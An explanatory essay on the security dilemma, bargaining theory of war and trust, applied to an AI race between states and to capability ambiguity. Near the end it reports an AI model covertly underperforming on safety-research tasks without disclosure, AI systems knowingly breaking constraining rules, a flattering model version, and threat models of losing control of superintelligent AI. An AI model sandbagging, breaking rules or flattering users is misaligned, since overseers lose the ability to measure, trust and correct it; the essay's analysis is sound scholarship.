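# Trust, expectations and security dilemmas between states and advanced AI systems

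## How states that want peace come to fear each other

In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The idea comes from international politics, where scholars use it to explain why governments that would gladly leave each other alone still build weapons, join rival alliances and sometimes fight. Researchers now apply it to the rivalry between countries that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some apply it to relations between people and AI systems.

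The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition that scholars call anarchy. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. That power frightens its neighbours, who gather more of their own. This can happen even if no group wants to harm another, and it has no natural end because no group ever feels entirely safe. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the nuclear standoff of 1950 as its most extreme case.

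The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but that long afterwards the historian often finds two sides that were each half right, caught in a predicament that put them at cross-purposes. Herz attributed the problem to the lack of a ruler over states, whereas Butterfield attributed it to how people think. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) explains that, in Butterfield's view, people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot grasp how threatening they look to others. According to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome this mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed.

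Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed the idea into something closer to a theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He pointed out that the dilemma is odd by the standards of ordinary life. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a country that builds a navy to protect its merchant ships can also use it to raid its neighbour's coast.

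### One spiral, step by step

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how this happens. Britain depended on imports, so it kept a fleet strong enough to hold the sea lanes open. Whatever British ministers intended, the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Germany then built a powerful fleet of its own, and British ministers asked why a country with Europe's most feared army would want one. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Because the German ships looked like preparation for an attack, Britain built more of its own, which gave Germans more reason to fear British sea power. This is a spiral, in which each side's defensive response confirms the other's fear and prompts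 a stronger response.

The damage happens when states infer hostile motives from each other's weapons. Jervis traces this to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own weapons frighten others, and they assume the other side knows they mean no harm. They therefore conclude that anyone who objects must have hostile plans. When the US Senate held hearings in 1949 on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it, and the senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet government that was simply afraid of NATO could not say so without seeming to admit that it was planning aggression.

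The naval race was only partly a security dilemma. Jervis accepts that the German fleet was directed against Britain and puts much of the blame for the enmity on German policy. Mistaking a greedy state for an insecure one has also done harm. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure country with limited grievances, partly because they thought the previous war had grown out of needless fear. The theory therefore does not justify conciliation in every case. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the same measures can feed the fear that drives an insecure one. Which advice applies depends on the other side's type, meaning its hidden characteristics, above all whether it would exploit an advantage.

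A state's actions seldom show whether its motives are offensive or defensive. Jervis (2001) noted in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. If he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, his motive was defensive. Later scholarship suggests that he also wanted leverage over West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he probably wanted that leverage to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes it defensive again. The answer depends on how far back one traces his reasons. Historians with access to archives still argue about it, and governments have to decide with less information and less time.

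Knowing that the other side wants only security does not always help much. Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for safety, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding standards of safety make that exchange impossible. For example, if each side feels safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe, even if neither wants to attack.

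### Attack, defence and telling them apart

All states live under anarchy, but only some pairs of them fall into spirals. This is partly because states differ in how badly they would suffer if they trusted wrongly. The more a state stands to lose, the more confident it must be of the other's restraint before it can risk restraint itself. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could safely wait until a troublemaker on the continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on all sides and could not, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Americans disagreed about the same kind of risk when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

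Jervis gave most weight to two other variables. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to destroy an army and take territory than to defend them. This balance affects arms races by changing how much each side must spend to offset the other's forces. Suppose country A adds forces worth 10 billion. If B can restore its safety with 5 billion of defences, and A can answer that with 2.5 billion, the responses shrink each round and total spending comes to about 20 billion. If B instead needs 12 billion to offset A's 10 billion, A then needs 14.4 billion, B needs 17.3 billion, and spending grows each round.

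The balance also affects crises by changing how much a state gains from moving first. When striking first brings an advantage, fear of a surprise attack is a reason to launch one. Leaders' beliefs about this advantage matter more than whether it exists. Before 1914 European governments remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and expected the attacker to win, so once war looked likely their armies hurried to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead, which would have threatened nobody. At sea, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, and neither navy felt the same pressure to strike first. Because the armies and navies served the same governments in the same crisis, this difference is fair evidence that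 beliefs about the balance mattered.

The other variable is whether weapons and deployments for defence look different from those for attack. If they do, a peaceful state can arm in a way that shows it is peaceful, and an offensive build-up gives warning. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on this distinction, with little result. Some defences, such as a line of forts, cannot be used to occupy another state's land, but others can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, and Booth and Wheeler report that Russian and Chinese planners see American missile defence as a shield that could support a disarming nuclear strike.

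Jervis's clearest contrast is between land-based and submarine-launched nuclear missiles. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each new one is a threat. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles could retaliate but could do little against the other side's submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

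Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; build-ups give warning | Doubly stable |

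Europe in 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, at least in its leaders' minds. Jervis thinks most of history looks more like the world at the top right. This picture is probably too simple in one respect, because making attack easier may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that their welfare follows a U-shape as attack gets easier. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace, and worst somewhere in the middle.

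### Two schools of realism

Scholars disagree about how much room this leaves for cooperation. The main dispute is within realism, the tradition that explains international politics by power and the lack of a world government. The best-known offensive realist is John Mearsheimer, author of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. According to The National Interest's review, *The Best Defense*, his theory holds that no state is ever truly secure without a world government, so each keeps trying to increase its share of world power, and any state that gets the chance will try to make itself unchallengeable. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the book a major theoretical advance but objected to its pessimism.

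Defensive realists think anarchy gives states an incentive to expand only under certain conditions. In *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, Taliaferro adds that states often expand because their leaders wrongly believe aggression is the only way to be safe, and that even two states that want only security can end up in a spiral of mutual hostility.

Realists disagree about whether a state can learn another's motives without taking on too much risk. Offensive realists say it cannot. Defensive realists argue that a state can reveal its motives through its military posture, for example by giving up weapons that only an attacker would need. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* finds this answer incomplete, because the gestures that would prove a state peaceful often leave it more exposed if the other side is not. Rosato goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great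 powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete.

"Almost invariably" is hard to reconcile with some of the historical record. Jervis notes that Britain and France welcomed increases in each other's arms after Hitler came to power. Shared enemies can override the fear. An offensive realist can reply that this was an alliance of convenience, and that fear between the leading rivals of an age has been much more persistent. This reply has some force, and the case of the leading rivals matters most for AI.

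### Why a bargain should beat a war

A spiral explains why states arm, but it does not by itself explain why they fight, because war destroys things that both sides value. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why two sides that know this do not avoid the losses by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and A would win with probability 60%. On average, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and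 *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The result requires only three fairly weak assumptions, which are that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. The third looks the most doubtful, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to reach an acceptable division, and that when they fail to do so, domestic politics tends to be the reason.

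That leaves two main ways for bargaining to fail between rational parties. The first is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has a secret weapon and knows its real chance of winning is 85%. War is now worth 75 to A. B still believes A's chance is 60% and will concede no more than 70, so no deal exists that both would sign. With these costs, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. A could announce its strength, but it would make the same announcement without the weapon to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe it. A could show B the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it.

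Fearon sets aside honest disagreement about how a complicated war would go, because strictly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. That is reasonable for his purpose, but with a technology that nobody has yet fought with, such disagreement may be a common reason for two governments to be optimistic at the same time.

The second failure is a commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% next year, and A promises to accept 60 permanently. Next year, war would be worth 80 to A, and A could threaten it to push B down to 20 or less. War today is worth 30 to B. Leaving aside what B enjoys in the meantime, B does better to fight now, even if A is sincere when it makes the promise. An attack launched because the attacker expects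 to be weaker later is a preventive attack. Fearon argues that its cause is A's inability to make a binding promise, rather than the growth of A's power by itself. Powell (2006) finds that the various commitment problems all involve large, rapid shifts in power.

On this view, the security dilemma and the bargaining model are compatible. Uncertainty about each other's types leads states to arm, and arming creates the secrets and sudden shifts in power that can make a bargain fail.

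### Where AI comes in

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Current models work as agents, carrying out long tasks autonomously, either alone or in large teams. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors.

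Governments have treated AI as a matter of military power for some years. When the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it argued that China could use them to build weapons and make faster military decisions. Some of the worry is the familiar one that a rival will gain better weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. A newer worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before a rival could respond. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Nobody has shown that AI can produce such a lead, but governments can fear one without proof. A state that expects a rival to gain one is in B's position, with A's chance of winning about to jump. When many countries are watching, some may also arm only because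 they expect others to.

The older theory dealt with states and their warships, while AI involves three kinds of party: states, private companies and the AI systems themselves. Companies build most of the leading systems, mostly for civilian customers, and their host governments do not fully control them or always know what they have built. The systems can also act in ways that neither the company nor the state intended. Warships could not act on their own, so the British Admiralty had to judge only the German government's intentions. A government facing a rival's AI has to judge the rival, the company and the system, and it has some of the same reasons to doubt its own AI.

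## Trust, and whether an AI race is a problem of trust or of opposed aims

Two governments may race to build advanced AI even though each would rather that both stopped. In that case, a lack of trust keeps them racing, and convincing evidence of peaceful aims could end the race. But if one of them wants to win, their aims conflict, and better information would only confirm the conflict.

### What trust means

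In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust narrowly, as the "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Because people hold beliefs with more or less confidence, Kydd measures trust as a probability. For example, an American official who sees a 70% chance that China would rather return restraint than exploit it has a trust of 0.7.

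The everyday idea of trust includes more than Kydd's definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that some philosophers tie trust to goodwill, which Kydd's definition does not require. If China's leaders preferred mutual restraint only because they feared losing control of their own AI, an American who knew this would have good reason to trust them in Kydd's sense.

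Trust also differs from reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard it as a kind of reliance with something added. For Annette Baier, people can be betrayed by those they trust but only disappointed by those they merely rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. By that standard, a government that inspected its rival's data centres would not trust the rival. In Kydd's sense it could, because it could still believe that the rival prefers restraint. A government can also rely on a hostile rival that holds back only for fear of punishment, without trusting it.

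Trust also differs from predictability. A rival that is certain to exploit any restraint is predictable but deserves no trust. Even a rival that sincerely prefers mutual restraint may be hard to predict, because it might race out of fear.

Kydd's definition of trust covers what the other side wants but not what it can do. Philosophers usually count competence among the conditions of trust. The omission is serious for AI because a government may sincerely want restraint but be unable to impose it on its companies or their AI systems.

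The definition also leaves open where a government's first estimate comes from. In *Before Hegemony*, Rathbun (2011) distinguishes strategic trust, which rests on information about another state's interests, from generalized trust, a belief about how trustworthy others are in general. Two presidents with different levels of generalized trust could read the same intelligence about China and start from quite different estimates.

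### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to race or to restrain their AI programmes, without knowing what the other will choose. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but restrains itself only if it expects the other to. In the table below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
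|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 instead of 4 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 4. Trust does not help, because a side that was certain of the other's restraint would exploit it. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, and which one occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

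Real governments do not know which of these games they are in. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains how Kydd models this uncertainty. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. A peaceful state has the preferences of the trust dilemma and a hostile one those of the prisoner's dilemma. Two peaceful states can cooperate, but a peaceful state and a hostile one end up racing.

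Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A gets 4*p* on average if it restrains and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Restraint has the higher average payoff only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. If A puts *p* at 60%, it will therefore race even though it thinks B will probably restrain.

A payoff of 0 for restraining alone may be too high for AI. If the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, the state that held back may lose its security altogether. If that outcome has a payoff of −4, restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 2 + *p*, and the threshold for *p* rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

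The threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is the amount a state loses by restraining rather than racing when the other races, and *G* is the amount it gains by restraining rather than racing when the other restrains. If *G* is 1, the threshold is 2/3 when *L* is 2 and 6/7 when *L* is 6.

This *p* is usually lower than trust in Kydd's sense, because a peaceful rival may race out of fear. If A is 80% sure that B is peaceful, and thinks a peaceful B has a 75% chance of restraining itself, then *p* is 60%.

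### How trust can grow

Low trust need not be permanent. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. In the two-round model that Yoder and Haynes describe, two states deal with one issue and then another. For reassurance to work, the first issue must matter little enough that a peaceful state will risk cooperating, but enough that a hostile state would rather take its gain immediately than wait. With the payoffs in their summary and trust of only 20%, the first issue must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. With trust of 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%.

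This result may not hold for AI, because the eventual winner could gain so much. A hostile state would pass up an early gain if hiding its hostility let it win a decisive advantage later. If that advantage is worth much more to it than mutual restraint is worth to a peaceful state, and trust starts low, there may be no first step that a peaceful state would take and a hostile one would not.

### The case that a race defeats itself

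The best-known arguments for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task, treat the rival's success as intolerable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind those arguments and try to show that they count against racing. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
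2. Governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival.
3. A race between such governments would therefore be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.
4. Each government would therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.
5. A moderately reliable way of checking on each other would be enough to keep both from racing.

Most of the argument is in the third step, which begins with the danger of war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have much less reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or China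 might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. Espionage does not easily solve the problem either, because China could keep pace by stealing the research and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any military could also defeat the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely, because it requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or interfere. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

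### Testing the premises

It is uncertain whether AI would give a state a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles or to build a leak-proof missile defence. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. If the doubters are right, states lose their strongest reason to race. They could still engage in a slower, more ordinary competition for smaller advantages, which Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover.

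Their assumption about motives is harder to defend. If Mearsheimer is right that states take any chance to dominate, each state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some public statements also suggest this motive. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced it is pursuing "global AI dominance", though rivals and analysts can read such statements in several ways.

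Whether a government prefers racing to mutual restraint depends on how much it values dominance and how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to the government and disaster is worth 0. Winning is worth 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra value of dominance, and the government thinks that racing alone would end in disaster with probability *r*. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*), and the government prefers mutual restraint only if *g* is less than *r*/(1 − *r*). If it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, it will want to race alone if dominance is worth over 11% more to it than shared security. At 50%, dominance would have to be worth more than twice as much, and at 1%, just over 1% more.

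Katzke and Futerman need only a non-negligible risk because they assume, in effect, that *g* is zero. That assumption is reasonable in a reply to people who say the United States must race purely in self-defence, but it does not show that actual governments are in a trust dilemma.

Leaders may also think *r* is tiny, accepting that losing control would be catastrophic but doubting that it will happen. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, and their point about rapid progress shows only that such progress raises the risk. Expert opinion gives leaders some room for doubt. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share its makers' goals. More evidence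 could change minds, and they point to recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules designed to constrain them.

Some people treat the danger of losing control as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, spend the time on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this argument assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety.

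The danger of concentrated power at home may deter leaders less than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Such concentration would harm the country, but a leader who expected to be one of the few in control might see it as a benefit. The danger would deter leaders who value their constitution, or who fear that a company or a general would end up controlling the system instead.

### How much trust would be enough

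Even if both governments are in a trust dilemma, they may need a lot of trust to escape it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the threshold is low because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Their argument leaves out *L*, the payoff for restraining alone. In the harsher example above, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 10 lowers the threshold from 6/7 to 6/13, or about 46%. But a decisive advantage also makes restraining alone much worse. If *L* falls from −4 to −40, the threshold returns to 6/7.

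Their own illustrations imply very different thresholds. One is a payoff table with 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. As printed, the table gives the 2 to the side that restrains alone. This contradicts the accompanying text and would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. With the 2 and the 0 swapped, the threshold is only 1/9.

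In the other illustration, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. With these numbers, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. The example leaves out the danger of war. If building also carried a 15% risk of a ruinous war, holding back would be safer.

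A threshold of 1/9 would allow very imperfect inspections, while one of 90% would require far better ones. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites.

### Arming without suspicion

States may also have reason to arm when they have no doubts about each other's motives. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms help a state deter attacks, take territory, and get its way in disputes that never lead to war.

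Arming is wasteful in this model because of a feedback loop. The more a state spends on deterrence, the less it has to lose by giving up peace. Suppose B earns 100 a year and an attack on A would be worth 70 to it. If B spends 20 on arms, peace is worth 80 and B has no reason to attack. If B spends 35, peace is worth only 65 and B would gain more by attacking. A then has to arm more to deter B, which makes peace worth less to A as well. The two can agree to limit their arms, but only to levels at which neither is tempted to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends this model to cases in which war breaks out.

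If Fearon is right, complete trust would not end competition over AI. The United States and China could each be sure the other wanted only security and still want stronger AI to improve their position in a dispute over Taiwan. But the feedback loop is probably weaker for commercial AI than for tanks, because commercial AI can make a country richer and so make peace worth more. The loop would apply better to a crash programme for superintelligence, which would take money and computing power away from civilian uses.

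### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China's public behaviour and official language do not yet suggest an attempt to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and stand to gain from competitive policies.

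The American record on racing is mixed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). President Trump has since declared that whoever wins in AI wins. But the government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that even the United States has not raced consistently.

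This evidence is suggestive, but much of it is indirect. The export decisions are evidence about American policy, and the self-interest of American companies does not show that their warnings are false. China's public conduct is more relevant, though China might act the same way in public while running a secret programme. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would be hard to hide, which makes a secret programme less likely, but their argument applies better to large data centres than to what researchers intend to do with them. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

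China may seem restrained because it sees little value in a race, or because it lacks the chips to run one. Offensive realists would add that a hostile state has good reason to look cooperative until it is strong enough to act. The evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that China is already sprinting than against the claim that it would sprint if it could. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

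## Ambiguity about what an AI system can do

A government deciding whether to hold back its AI programme has to judge how strong its rival's AI is and will soon be. It can begin to assess a rival's missiles by counting them, but with AI there is much less to count. Governments therefore face capability ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what an AI system can do now or will soon be able to do.

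### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that the important progress in AI happens in datasets, private code and computing clusters, where outsiders cannot easily assess it. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks countries can make informed estimates of each other's computing power. But he warns that even an exact figure would leave much uncertain, since a country can operate a data centre on foreign territory, use the same chips for many purposes, and get more out of each chip with better algorithms.

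What a model can do also depends on how much computing power its users use, since they can let it work on a problem for longer or run many copies at once. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A foreign analyst who tests a public model on an ordinary budget may see only part of what the same model does for its developer.

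The developer may also have better models than the ones it sells. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that much of the speed-up came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had much better access than a foreign government could expect without spies, but could not narrow the range further.

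Hidden models conceal the trend in AI capabilities as well as their current level. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence from the published report, so outsiders have to trust METR for some of its conclusion.

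Tests of public models also become less informative as the models improve. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To measure it, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model passes nearly every task, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

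METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, but in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that the models' abilities were getting harder to measure. Estimates also go out of date quickly. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of about three.

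Work without checkable answers is harder to test, because experts have to judge each result. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Everyday research is also messier than test tasks. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

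Even a developer can misjudge what its own model can do. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as capabilities research but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research, often without disclosing that it was doing less. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI warned researchers could mistake this underperformance for a limit on the model's abilities.

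Testing may lag behind AI capabilities for some time. When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### How two honest estimates can rule out a deal

Ambiguity about what an AI system can do affects whether states go to war, because states bargain based on what they expect from a fight. Take again a prize worth 100 and a war that would cost each side 10. State A believes its AI gives it an 80% chance of winning, while state B puts A's chance at 50%. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from war, so it demands at least 70. B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so it demands at least 40. Their demands add up to at least 110, so no split of the 100 satisfies both.

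The costs of war can offset a disagreement of at most 20 percentage points, but here the two sides are 30 points apart. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or dishonest.

Careful people already disagree this widely about AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. thezvi takes METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. If A's advisers held one view and B's held the other, the two governments could easily be 30 points apart. Rendall and colleagues describe a more direct cause of misplaced confidence. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already broken into its computer systems. The rival could correct the mistake by revealing the break-in, but would then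 lose its access.

The cost of war limits how much harm such disagreements can do. If war cost each side 25, A would demand 55 and B 25, leaving 20 to spare. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a more general result that peace is certain only when the joint cost of war is large enough. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would cost so much that they should be able to strike a deal despite very different estimates, unless one of them thinks AI could defeat the other's deterrent. Ambiguity about capabilities is more dangerous when the sides expect to fight with cyberattacks or a blockade, because they expect that to cost much less.

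### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, rather than AGI itself. During that period, governments know that something very powerful is coming, but they don't know who is close to building it or how a rival will react. She compares this to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period creates more chances to miscalculate, so she concludes that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow progress in secret.

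She also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and to find risks in its own plans. If rivals built their simulations to shared standards, they might expect similar consequences from the same move, even if they still wanted different things.

The missile race of the late 1950s supports part of Kreps's case. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Ambiguity had driven the build-up, as Kreps would expect, but the build-up continued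 after the United States learned the true numbers, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

Brundage thinks the speed of AI development is itself a danger. In 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies racing towards that point have a strong reason to skimp on safety, and he argues that they already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes spent many months testing a finished model before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that testing may have become more efficient, but argues that companies should then have been fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its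 users.

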